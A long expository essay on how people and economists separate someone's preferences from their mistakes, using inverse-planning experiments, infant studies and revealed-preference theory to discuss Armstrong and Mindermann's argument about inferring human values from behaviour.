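The circle could see the whole maze, but people often act on mistaken beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a student who leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He walks past a Korean truck and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears anywhere.

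The model reaches this conclusion by considering beliefs and desires together. If $S$ is the situation, $V$ is what the student sees, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, $D$ is his desires and $A$ is his action, then

$$\Pr(B_0, B_1, D, V, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\,\Pr(B_1 \mid V, B_0)\,\Pr(V \mid S)\,\Pr(B_0, D, S).$$

The factors, from right to left, are what the observer expected beforehand, what someone in that situation would see, how he would change his mind on seeing it, and what he would then do. If he liked Korean food best, he would probably not have walked past the truck. If he liked Lebanese best, he would have stayed when he found it. The remaining explanation is that he hoped for something else.

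In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios like this one. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were correlated at 0.72 for desires and could not predict the belief ratings at all. A version in which walking took no effort correlated at 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs. A set of rules based on the direction of movement predicted beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77) but desires much worse (0.62).

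In the second experiment, 176 participants had to work out where three food carts were by watching a hungry man search for them. They knew which food he preferred but could not see the carts. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the rules based on movement. Observers can therefore use a person's behaviour to learn about either the person's preferences or their surroundings, depending on what the observers already know.

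These results are impressive, but the researchers had excluded the kinds of explanation that make the general problem hard. The student's beliefs could only be about which truck was where, so nobody had to consider stranger beliefs, such as that walking past the Korean truck would make a volcano erupt. The researchers also left out five of the 78 scenarios they had generated because those were inconsistent with a rational agent. This is reasonable for a test of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but the reported fits don't show how people interpret behaviour that makes no sense.

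Effort matters because it lets observers work out how much someone wants a thing as well as which thing she wants. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) propose that from a young age we assume that people choose whatever gives them the most reward relative to its cost, and they call this the "naïve utility calculus". Suppose the dieter walks ten steps for cake when there is fruit two steps away. If she is choosing the option with the higher reward minus cost, then

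$$R_{\text{cake}} - 10 > R_{\text{fruit}} - 2,$$

so she likes cake more than fruit by over 8 steps' worth of effort. If the cake had been two steps away and the fruit ten, taking the cake would show only that she doesn't prefer fruit by more than 8. Liu (2021) makes a similar point about someone choosing between an apple and a banana, where one choice could reflect either what she likes or what is easier to get.

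This calculation only works if the observer knows how unpleasant walking is for her. If she has a sore knee that makes each step twice as unpleasant, the same walk shows that she prefers cake by over 16. We often know such things about our friends, which may be partly why we read them better than strangers.

Facial expressions help too. Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, varied whether a person had wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and found that observers could work out what the person wanted from the person's reaction in every case. If the student's face falls when he sees the Lebanese truck, we can probably tell that he wanted something else before he turns back. But this works only if people do look unhappy when they don't get what they want.

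What we think one person's goals are also affects how we judge the people around her. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended inverse planning to goals that concern someone else, such as helping or hindering a person who is trying to climb a hill or open a box. The climber's goal is usually obvious, but a dieter's may not be. If a host hides the cake as she arrives, a guest who thinks she wants to keep to her diet will see him as kind, and one who thinks she came for the cake will see him as mean. Both guests may be reasoning well from what they believe about her.

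### What one-year-olds expect

Babies expect agents to be efficient. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, using the fact that infants lose interest in something they have seen many times and look longer at something that surprises them. In the best-known version of the experiment, infants watch a ball jump over a barrier to reach a goal until they are bored with it. The experimenters then remove the barrier. Infants look longer if the ball makes the same jump, which is now unnecessary, than if it goes straight to the goal, even though the straight path is new to them.

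*12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events* (Wagner, 2018) describes the theory that György Gergely and Gergely Csibra based on such results. In this theory, infants represent a goal, an action and the constraints of the surroundings, and expect the action to reach the goal efficiently within those constraints. If they know any two of these, they can work out the third. For instance, an infant who sees a ball jump on its way to a goal can infer that there is a barrier, even if it is hidden.

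Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that infants can work out goals without any idea of beliefs or desires. The infant only needs to represent where the barrier is and where the ball will end up. Csibra later reviewed the evidence on infants under a year old and again concluded that they could attribute goals to actions without understanding desires. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children attribute beliefs and desires to people by the age of five, assuming that people plan their actions to get the most out of them, but it remains unclear how this develops from what infants know.

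It is very unlikely that anyone taught infants this young to assume efficiency. They may be born with the assumption or learn it from watching people and from their own movements. The assumption also seems short, which might make the intended pair of planner and reward function less complex than Armstrong and Mindermann suspected. But expecting a ball to take the shortest path only tells an infant where the ball is going. That kind of knowledge doesn't help choose between the two readings of the dieter at the party, since both agree that she was going to the cake.

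### Recognising a failed plan

We can often tell what someone was trying to do even when they fail. Psychologists have found that 18-month-old children who watch an adult fail at something will try to help. This ability is hard to explain if observers assume that people act optimally. It is also hard to explain if they assume that mistakes are random slips, because a bad plan may lead to a whole series of actions that each look deliberate.

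*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a maze with three coloured gems behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. One agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, then finds that it needs another key and can no longer get one. It should have picked up two other keys first. It will never reach the blue gem, but we can see that it was trying to.

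The researchers modelled the agent as a planner that considers a limited number of possible situations, moves towards the most promising one it has found, and plans again when it gets there. With the settings used in most of their tests, it considers an average of about 38 of the maze's roughly 100,000 possible situations before it moves. Using up the key too early is therefore an ordinary result of not looking far enough ahead.

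The study compared this limited planner with a Boltzmann model on ten paths, six with a detour or a failure. Eight people rated the likely goals every six steps. The limited planner's correlation with their average ratings was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. In one case the agent picked up a key and seemed to be heading for the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key it needed for the blue one. People switched to blue, but the Boltzmann model still favoured yellow because it treats backtracking as fairly likely noise. With eight people this is only a pilot study, but the difference is large and in the direction we would expect.

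An observer who uses this model can say that using the key was a mistake, because a planner that looked further ahead would not have done it. But the observer must first decide that the agent wanted a gem. The three gems were the only goals on the list, so nobody had to consider an agent that simply wanted to open that door. The researchers list the small number of goals as a limitation, since people can want almost anything. With a longer list, some failures would look like successful attempts to reach an unusual goal.

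### Do people who agree read each other correctly?

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree. Since behaviour alone would not lead them to the same answer, they conclude that people must share normative assumptions. This seems right, and the experiments show what some of these assumptions might be. But observers could share a false assumption and so agree on a wrong answer.

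The experiments are weaker evidence of agreement between people than the high correlations suggest, because they compare the models with average ratings, which may hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. The participants in the two studies by Baker's group were also either people at MIT or US residents who took part online, so we can't tell whether people elsewhere would have judged the circles in the same way.

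One of the mazes shows how observers might agree and be wrong. The circle went through a gap in the wall and then turned towards A. Before it turned, participants thought B was the most likely destination and A only about half as likely, because there was a shorter way to A. But the experimenters had chosen A as the destination first and then drawn a path to it through the gap. A circle has no goals, so in a sense nobody was wrong. But if it had been a person who didn't know the shorter way, the observers would have misjudged her goal because they all assumed she knew it.

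To find out whether shared assumptions are true, we need cases in which we know the person's goal in some other way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had a small set of such cases, in which five people solved 30 puzzles each, and used the limited planner to infer their goals from their moves. Three quarters of the way through a puzzle, the goal it rated most likely was correct 79 per cent of the time when there were three gems to choose from, and 73 per cent of the time in another puzzle with five possible words to spell. Random guessing would have been correct 33 and 20 per cent of the time. So the assumption that people look a limited distance ahead and then replan is roughly true of people solving puzzles. The test assumes that they were trying to solve the puzzles, which few of us would doubt.

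Baker and colleagues suggest that our assumptions about each other are most accurate where people have had to plan well for a very long time, such as in moving around to find food. People may be efficient at this and expect others to be. But we may extend the same expectation to situations in which people plan badly, such as choosing between gambles. Baker and colleagues think this might explain why experiments on irrationality are so striking. If we had already expected most people to get the question about Linda wrong, the result would not have surprised us. This evidence is indirect, since a result can surprise us for other reasons, but it suggests that when we misjudge other people, we usually overestimate how rational they are.

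One advantage observers have is the same kind of mind as the people they observe. Someone who has given in to cake may recognise the signs in the dieter. However, mistakes that observers would make too, such as anchoring, are harder to notice.

Observers from another culture may go wrong for a different reason. Suppose the dieter grew up in a place where a polite guest refuses cake twice before accepting it. Two hosts who don't know this offer her a slice, she says no, and both conclude that she doesn't want any. They are wrong, even though they correctly assumed that she acts efficiently. They didn't consider that she might also want to be polite and expect them to ask again. This kind of error is easy to correct, because the hosts can offer twice more or someone can explain the custom.

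The disagreement about whether eating the cake is a lapse is harder to resolve this way. Talking to people who know her well might lead the hosts to agree, but they would still be relying on their shared view of which of her reactions show what she really wants.

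## How do economists separate preferences from mistakes?

Economists have long tried to infer what people want without relying on much knowledge of how they think. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they buy at which prices, with no theory of what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we conclude that she prefers the one she bought. Economists call this *revealed preference*, and have used it both to predict what people will buy and to judge what makes them better off.

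### What shopping can show

Suppose the dieter spends 5 on each of two shopping trips. On the first, a slice of cake costs 1 and a bowl of fruit costs 2, and she buys one slice and two bowls. On the second, the prices are swapped, and she buys two slices and one bowl. The second basket would have cost only 4 on the first trip, so she apparently prefers the first basket. But the first basket would have cost only 4 on the second trip, so she also apparently prefers the second. If she prefers more food to less, no consistent set of preferences fits both trips.

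Sydney Afriat found a general test for such conflicts in the 1960s. Write $p_t$ for the prices on trip $t$ and $x_t$ for the basket she bought. A *utility function* gives a number to each basket, much as a reward function gives a number to each action. Afriat proved that some utility function that always rises with more goods explains every purchase exactly when we can find a number $U_t$ for each basket and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each trip such that, for every pair of trips,

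$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The last term is the extra amount that basket $s$ would have cost on trip $t$, converted into utility. If basket $s$ was cheaper on that trip than the one she bought, it has to be worth less to her. In the example, the other basket would have cost 1 less on each trip, so we need $U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding these gives $0 \le -\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, which is impossible because $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both positive.

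The test assumes that she prefers more food to less. Without this assumption, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any purchases, just as a reward of zero fits any policy.

Passing the test does not settle what she wants, either. Suppose she had bought one slice and three bowls on the second trip instead. Afriat's inequalities then have many solutions. With both $\lambda$s set to 1 and $U_1$ to 0, any $U_2$ from 1 to 2 satisfies them. If $U_2$ is 1, the utility function Afriat builds from these numbers makes her indifferent between the first basket and four bowls of fruit with no cake. If $U_2$ is 2, she prefers the four bowls. More trips at other prices would narrow this range.

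Her inconsistent purchases rule out every utility function only if she never makes mistakes. Suppose she values a basket at the number of slices multiplied by the number of bowls, so that she should spend half her money on each. If she reads the two price tags the wrong way round when fruit is more expensive, she will want two bowls for every slice, and with 5 to spend she ends up with exactly one slice and two bowls. The same mistake explains the second trip. She might instead care only about cake but have a habit of spending four fifths of her money on whatever is more expensive. This also produces both baskets, and on the first trip it leaves her with four fewer slices of cake than she could have bought. The habit would produce the same baskets whatever she wanted.

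On a third account, she made no mistake. Perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality, so that to her a slice of cake priced at 2 is a different and better good than a slice priced at 1. The two trips then offered different goods, and her choices don't conflict.

Economists who measure departures from rationality can also attribute the same departure to different causes. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* proposes a measure of how far someone's choices about risky prospects are from expected utility theory, the rule for weighing prizes that Ramsey's method assumed. The distance can be interpreted as a distortion in the person's beliefs, utility or perception of prices. In three large experiments, many participants maximised some utility function but not expected utility. Dembo notes that methods for estimating preferences from data that contain errors always add assumptions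 about those preferences.

### Several preferences instead of one mistake

Economists can also explain inconsistent choices by assuming that a person has more than one ranking. In an example by Luce and Raiffa, a diner offered steak or chicken takes the chicken, but when the menu also has frog's legs he takes the steak. No single ranking of the dishes can explain both choices, but two rankings can, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The switch may even be reasonable, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs probably knows how to cook a steak.

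Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, proved that $n-1$ rankings are always enough to explain what someone chooses from every possible menu of $n$ options, however strange the choices are.

To see why, suppose $b$ is an option she does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other options, take a ranking that puts that option first and $b$ second, which gives $n-1$ rankings. If she chooses something other than $b$, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. If she chooses $b$, some option must be missing from the menu. The ranking with the missing option first then explains her choice, because $b$ is the best option available.

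Because enough rankings can explain any pattern of choice, Kalai and colleagues suggested judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs. One ranking is ordinary rationality, and two may give real insight into the diner. As the number of options $n$ grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need the full $n-1$ rankings. An explanation with that many rankings explains nothing, because it has roughly one ranking for each option.

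This preference for simplicity has a familiar problem, which is that the simplest explanation can be wrong. If a guest at a tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake, most of us would guess that he likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy. But someone who knew only his choices, and not that the options were slices of cake, would need ten rankings to explain his choices among 1,000 slices, and that explanation would be nothing like the right one. Kalai and colleagues admit that their measure ignores context, and they also raise a more basic doubt. Even when a single ranking fits everything a person does, we would hesitate to accept it if we found out that it put at the top whatever was plainly worst for them, which we could not learn from the choices alone.

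### Beliefs, tastes and the weather

With fruit worth 0 to the dieter and cake worth 1, Ramsey's method put her belief in rain at 75 per cent. The method assumed that cake is worth the same to her in any weather.

Suppose instead that she thinks rain only 50 per cent likely, but that every treat is worth half as much again to her on a wet day and half as much on a dry one. Cake if it rains is then worth $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$, as before. Cake if it stays dry is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, also as before. In general, only the product of probability and utility affects what she chooses:

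$$p(s)\,u(x,s) = q(s) \left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x,s)\right].$$

Here $s$ is the weather and $x$ the treat. We can replace her probabilities $p$ with any others, $q$, as long as $q$ gives a positive probability to everything she thinks possible. The term in brackets is a new utility function that compensates for the change in probabilities. Economists call a utility function that varies with circumstances *state-dependent*.

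State-dependent utility is sometimes a real possibility. A farmer who accepts poor odds on a bet that pays out in a drought may expect a drought, or may just know that she will need the money more if one comes. It is hard to believe that someone values money differently depending on how a coin lands, and economists usually assume that people don't. As in Lewis's argument about scrambled beliefs and desires, the same behaviour can be explained by attributing different beliefs to someone and adjusting her desires to compensate.

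### Choices with consequences later

Economists have studied what can be inferred from decisions made over time, such as when to replace a car. The survey by Rawat and Rust sets out the basic difficulty. A person's choices depend on her rewards, how much weight she gives the future and what she believes will follow from each action, but an observer sees only the choices. The dieter, for example, has two states, party and home, and two actions, eat and decline. Two numbers fully describe her behaviour, the probability that she eats in each state. Explaining them involves nine unknowns: four rewards, one weight on the future and four beliefs about where she will be next. Rust showed in 1994 that these unknowns cannot be recovered without further assumptions, and Magnac and Thesmar returned to the question in 2002.

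Suppose a woman eats cake at 90 per cent of parties. Under the Boltzmann formula, with its rationality setting at 1, eating is worth $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ more to her than declining, including the consequences as she weighs them. This figure fits both a small harm the next day that she counts in full and one twice as large that she counts at half. Economists usually treat a low weight on the future as a taste, so even if they knew she counted the harm at half, they would not automatically call eating the cake a mistake.

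There is also a reward function that always fits her behaviour. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, here $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.11$ for eating and $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.30$ for declining. The formula turns these back into exactly 90 and 10 per cent. Every state then has a total value of zero, so the future does not affect her choice. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It is a probabilistic version of the degenerate pair in which a greedy planner gets a point for whatever the person does. Econometricians arrived at it without thinking about planners.

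Economists usually make assumptions about enough of the unknowns that behaviour determines the rest. They often fix the weight on the future in advance. They assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the actual odds. And for each state they pick one *anchor action*, usually doing nothing, and assume they know its reward. If the dieter's reward for declining is zero in every state, two unknown rewards remain and we observe two probabilities, so there is exactly one solution. Rawat and Rust warn that the anchor is "far from innocuous". If her true reward for declining isn't zero, the model will still fit her behaviour perfectly but may wrongly predict what she would do under new conditions.

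Some conclusions do not depend on the anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all the reward functions that fit her behaviour, including the trivial one, give the same answer about how much better one policy would be for her than another, provided that her surroundings and her weight on the future stay the same. But the proof assumes that the Boltzmann formula describes how she chooses, so the comparisons always treat what she usually does as usually better for her.

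Occasionally, economists assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers choose where to serve only to win the game. This let them infer what servers believed about their chances. Tennis is unusual because its rules define what the player is trying to do.

### One formula, opposite advice

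Economists usually explain the dieter's refusal of cake at 10 per cent of parties differently from the Boltzmann model. They assume that she never errs, and that private reasons which vary from day to day, such as a large lunch, sometimes lead her to refuse. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when these reasons follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, they produce the same choice probabilities as valuing randomness for its own sake, which is how machine-learning researchers often describe the Boltzmann formula. A record of her choices therefore cannot show whether she had private reasons or valued randomness.

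The formula also allows a third explanation, that the refusals are mistakes. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) gives axioms under which someone's choices determine both her true preferences and how prone she is to error. The Boltzmann formula is the special case in which her error-proneness is constant. The axioms give a unique answer because they restrict the form mistakes can take.

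Which of these accounts is true matters to a host deciding whether to offer a choice or serve everyone cake. Both accounts give the guest an average reward of 0 for declining and 2.2 for eating cake, and they differ only in the planner. If her refusals have private reasons, choosing for herself is worth $\ln(e^{2.2} + 1) \approx 2.3$ to her, because she takes the cake on the days when she wants it. That is more than the 2.2 she gets if the host always serves her cake. If her refusals are slips, choosing for herself gives her cake 90 per cent of the time, for an average of about 2.0, and always serving her cake raises this to 2.2. So the host should let her choose on the first account and serve her cake on the second.

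The same question arises in large policy studies. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under high car taxes and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise revenue, reduce carbon emissions and make most Danes better off. Denmark could check the first two claims by trying the reform, but the third also depends on the assumption that drivers buy the cars that are good for them.

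### Would she be better off without the choice?

Even if we know that someone is perfectly rational, her choices may not tell us which situations are good for her. Kőszegi and Rabin made this point in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* in 2007, a decade before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. They noted that people's welfare may depend on the options they had as well as the one they chose. A dieter might enjoy a party most when there is no cake, because refusing cake is unpleasant and eating it is worse than never having seen it.

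We might try to find out whether a woman who eats cake at a party is making a mistake by asking her beforehand if she would like the host to put the cake away. Gul and Pesendorfer built a theory of temptation on choices like this one. If she could have the cake removed and doesn't, they conclude that she would not be better off without it. Kőszegi and Rabin replied that she might dislike asking, because it means admitting that she can't resist the cake. She then says nothing and has a worse evening than if there had been no cake. Her behaviour is the same as that of a woman who isn't tempted, or of one who wrongly expects to resist.

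Their general result is that any behaviour, combined with any claim about which environments are good for people, is consistent with perfect rationality. They give the example of someone who would most like a painful death that she had no chance to avoid, but who prefers cake whenever she has a choice. She will always choose cake, so her choices never reveal her favourite outcome. Offering her a choice between menus doesn't help, because if she chose a menu containing only death, she would still have had the chance to avoid it.

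Nobody believes such a person exists, and Kőszegi and Rabin use her only to show that we need common sense as well as data to rule her out. Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. Someone who always gives to beggars may enjoy giving, or may feel guilty if he refuses and wish he had taken another street. In a longer treatment, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) consider a person who dislikes having less than others but dislikes hurting them even more, so she never acts on her envy and her choices don't reveal it.

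### Keeping only the choices that agree

If choices cannot reveal the preferences behind them, we could judge what is good for people without inferring those preferences. Bernheim and Rangel take this approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008; journal version 2009). They argue that we can take people's choices as a guide to what is good for them simply because people made them, not because they reflect some hidden objective.

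They describe a choice situation as a menu $X$ together with a condition $d$. The condition is anything that may affect what the person picks but that should not matter to someone choosing on her behalf, such as the order of the items or a number she has just seen. Write $C(X,d)$ for what she is willing to choose. Then $x$ is better for her than $y$, written $x\,P^*y$, if

$$y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every accepted situation } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

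In words, she never picks $y$ when $x$ is available. This relation cannot form a cycle, however erratic her choices are. If cake were better than fruit, fruit better than a tart, and the tart better than cake, she could not choose anything from a menu of all three, because each would have a better alternative on the menu. That contradicts the fact that she does choose something.

Because the relation is this cautious, it often fails to rank two options. Suppose the dieter will pay up to 2 for a slice of cake after seeing a low number, and up to 6 after seeing a high one. If the slice costs less than 2, buying it is better for her, and if it costs more than 6, keeping the money is better. At prices in between, whether she buys depends on which number she saw, so the relation doesn't rank the two options. If the numbers moved her limit only between 3.9 and 4.1, this would happen only at prices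 in that narrow range. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their criterion approaches ordinary revealed preference as a person's choices become more consistent.

The gap does not shrink for the dieter who refuses a slice of cake a week ahead and accepts it at the party, because there are only two options and she has chosen both. Some people will say the earlier choice is the better guide, because she was not being tempted when she made it. Others will say she only appreciates cake when it is in front of her, and that she was overthinking it a week ahead. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this pattern and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

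Letting her choose which of her choices should count does not seem to settle the question. She would have to decide at some time, and if she decides before the party, she is again choosing from a distance. It seems arbitrary to let one choice from a distance decide whether choices from a distance are better. Asking her to choose how to choose would only raise the same question again.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to exclude suspect situations, where there is evidence that the person did not understand his options. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that his choices in other situations contradict. If a man chooses one thing when he hears the options and another when he reads them, and he was reading in the dark, we should go by what he chose when he heard them. Bernheim and Rangel's own example is American visitors to Britain who look left before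 stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. We can recognise this as a mistake without a theory of what the visitors most deeply want.

This rule is modest and sensible, but it probably doesn't cover the dieter, who knows that it is cake, what it will do to her diet and that she can leave. We could still exclude her choice at the party by arguing that temptation distorts her judgement. Bernheim and Rangel do something like this for drug addicts, because they think there is evidence from neuroscience that repeated use makes the brain overestimate rewards in response to familiar cues. The case would be much weaker for a slice of cake, and anyone who excluded her choice would mostly be stating a view about how she ought to decide.

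Deciding what counts as a condition and what counts as part of the option also takes judgement. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. The flavour of the cake would stay the same, but the fact that she chose it at the party would not, so the flavour is part of the option and the time of choosing is a condition. They accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere, in which case their method at least shows where the analysts disagree.

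Because the criterion never overrules an accepted choice, it cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time. If the dieter takes the cake in every accepted situation, cake counts as better for her by definition.

### Finding mistakes by offering bets

Kőszegi and Rabin are more optimistic about identifying mistakes, at least when a person can be wrong about a fact. In one of their examples, someone bets on a fair coin that has just landed heads three times. One bet pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails, an average of 105. The other pays 85 on heads and 120 on tails, an average of 102.50. She chooses the second. After three tails in a row, she makes the mirror-image choice. When she has seen no earlier flips, she chooses the bet with the higher average payoff.

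If she values money the same however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is due after a run of heads, which is the *gambler's fallacy*. Once we know this, we can make sense of her other choices. Suppose that after three heads she can choose between two bets. The first gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The second gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. If she chooses the first, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the outcome she expects, so she likes oranges better than apples. An observer who assumed that she understood coins could not have explained this choice.

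Kőszegi and Rabin's chapter *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) gives a general procedure for separating preferences from mistakes. Economists first make a minimal assumption about preferences, usually that people prefer more money to less, so that bets reveal beliefs. They then compare those beliefs with the facts. If the two differ, they look for a theory of the mistake that explains as much of the person's other behaviour as possible.

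The method also works for beliefs about oneself. A week before the party, we could offer the dieter a payment for correctly predicting whether she will eat the cake, small enough not to change what she does there. If she predicts that she will decline but eats it at nine parties out of ten, she is wrong about herself. Her predictions would distinguish a woman who doesn't foresee the lapse from one who foresees it and prefers not to ask for help, which, as we saw, their other choices might never do. They would not show that eating the cake was a mistake, because she may be bad at predicting how much she will want it and right to eat it when the time comes.

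Giordano and colleagues asked heroin addicts how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed time in the future. The study used real money and real drugs, and all the participants were long-term addicts who knew the situation well. Those who were satiated when they answered offered significantly less for the same future dose than those in withdrawal. Kőszegi and Rabin take this to show that people who are not craving underestimate what craving is like. If so, 16-year-olds who try smoking may be making a mistake about their own futures. The difference is good evidence that someone was misjudging, but it could have been the people in withdrawal, who may have overvalued the dose. To decide, we would need to know what the dose was worth to participants when the time came.

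Kőszegi and Rabin admit that a determined defender of rationality can explain by preferences any behaviour that a theory of mistakes explains. If a gambler bets on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails, the defender can suppose that the gambler enjoys betting this way. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it has to invent a new taste for every new choice, whereas the gambler's fallacy predicts choices in advance. This appeal to simplicity is strong here because the two theories make different predictions about choices we haven't seen yet. It would lose its force if we already knew what the gambler would choose in every situation.

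### Is there a rational person inside?

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that economists who want to correct people's choices usually assume that each person has a consistent set of preferences, which errors in attention or self-control prevent them from acting on. They described this as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell, and argued that psychology gives us no reason to believe such an agent exists.

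Suppose a dieter takes cake when it is at the front of a buffet and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Working out what she would choose with unlimited attention, memory and willpower might not settle which she prefers, because she might still be drawn to whatever is nearest. Finding something appealing because it is near is not an error in reasoning. She may have no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of their position, and if so, we can't call either choice a departure from her true preference. Bernheim and Rangel mention that Sugden had earlier rejected choice as a basis for judging welfare, partly because it is so hard to find a convincing set of preferences behind inconsistent choices.

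They answer that they don't need one. If the dieter sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, they say that neither is better for her. This avoids the objection but gives little help to a caterer who has to put something at the front. In a later paper, Bernheim again preferred to define welfare by choice, and argued that inferring well-being from behaviour and measuring it directly both have serious conceptual difficulties.

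Kőszegi and Rabin doubt that we can say what it means for someone to have chosen wrongly from a given menu. They think no data could show whether a woman who took cake when fruit was also on offer would have been happier taking the fruit from that same menu. With assumptions or measurements, we can compare how she fares when both are on offer with how she fares when there is only fruit. This comparison is more useful to a host anyway, because he controls the menu but not what she takes from it.

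People can also tell us whether they regard their own choices as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid participants to report which principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a principle they had endorsed, the experimenters pointed this out and let them reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the principle. This is good evidence that people sometimes fall short of their own standards rather than the economist's, and it doesn't depend on assuming that they have a rational agent inside them. But the principles only require consistency. A dieter who turns down cake a week ahead and then eats it at the party could become consistent by refusing it at the party or by accepting it a week ahead.

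### How far the parallel with planners and rewards goes

Economists' utility functions correspond to reward functions, and their claims about beliefs, errors and attention belong in the planner. Translated this way, much of what they found is the same result, that behaviour alone cannot determine both values and rationality. The observer has to supply normative assumptions or assumptions about the planner, such as rational expectations, anchor actions or lists of situations in which choices are suspect.

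The translation fails when the menu, or set of available options, can change. Amin and Singh treated adding a constant to every reward as a mere change of units, since it never changes what anyone does. Kőszegi and Rabin's tempted guest shows when this is safe. If we subtract 3 from the reward of every outcome at parties with cake, and she has no say in whether there is cake, her behaviour stays the same. But the subtraction matters a great deal to the host who decides whether to bake. So even an observer who knew her planner exactly could not tell from her behaviour how parties with cake compare for her with parties without it, which a helper who controls her surroundings needs to know. This is a separate problem from the one Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

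The parallel also understates how much we can learn about mistaken beliefs. A planner includes the person's factual beliefs, which we can check against the world. If we assume that she likes money, her bet on a coin shows what she expects from it, and we can toss the coin ourselves to test that expectation. We can't check the weight she gives to tomorrow in this way, because there is nothing outside her for it to match.

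Economists rarely consider that people might want the opposite of what they choose. Afriat's theorem assumes that the shopper wants more of each good, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person betting wants more money, and Bernheim and Rangel count a person's choice of an option in that option's favour. These assumptions rule out reversed preferences before the analysis starts. That is why Bernheim and Rangel can prove that small inconsistencies in choice have little effect on their conclusions about welfare, while Armstrong and Mindermann's helper, who has to allow for the negated reward function, cannot guarantee keeping regret below half of the worst possible.

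## What extra assumptions could make human values inferable?

Economists reach definite conclusions about what people want partly because they start from assumptions, such as that a shopper prefers more food to less. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. A normative assumption favours some compatible pairs of values and rationality over others. Nobody could derive it from observation, because all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour.

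Suppose the dieter eats cake at a party and says the next morning that she shouldn't have. An observer considers two readings equally likely: she preferred to eat the cake and enjoys complaining, or eating it was a lapse that she regrets. Both readings predict the cake and the remark equally well, so hearing the remark leaves the odds even. If the observer also assumes that an account on which people regret their real mistakes is four times as credible as one on which they don't, the probability of the lapse reading rises to 80 per cent. The observer still expects her to eat cake at the next party and complain the morning after, because both readings predict that.

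The observer can make this adjustment after each observation or build it into the prior probabilities at the start. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong notes that these methods are equivalent, although one may be much easier to compute than the other.

### Regret as a sign of a mistake

In his post, Armstrong proposes treating the feeling of regret (not the measure of lost value) as accurate information about what someone wants. In his example, a man has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone.

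Let $\alpha$ be how much more he values the sword than the phone, and let $\beta$ be how much he likes saying that he is happy, whatever he got. Let $\gamma$ be the extra value of saying so after getting the sword, and $\delta$ the extra value after getting the phone. If he is perfectly rational, his remarks show that

$$\beta + \gamma \ge 0 \ge \beta + \delta,$$

and if he is perfectly anti-rational, both inequalities reverse. Neither case tells us anything about $\alpha$, because he doesn't control which gift he gets, and a man who wanted the phone might just like sounding pleased about swords. If we assume that his regret is accurate, $\alpha$ cannot be negative, and every pair on which he prefers the phone drops out. We still expect him to say exactly the same things.

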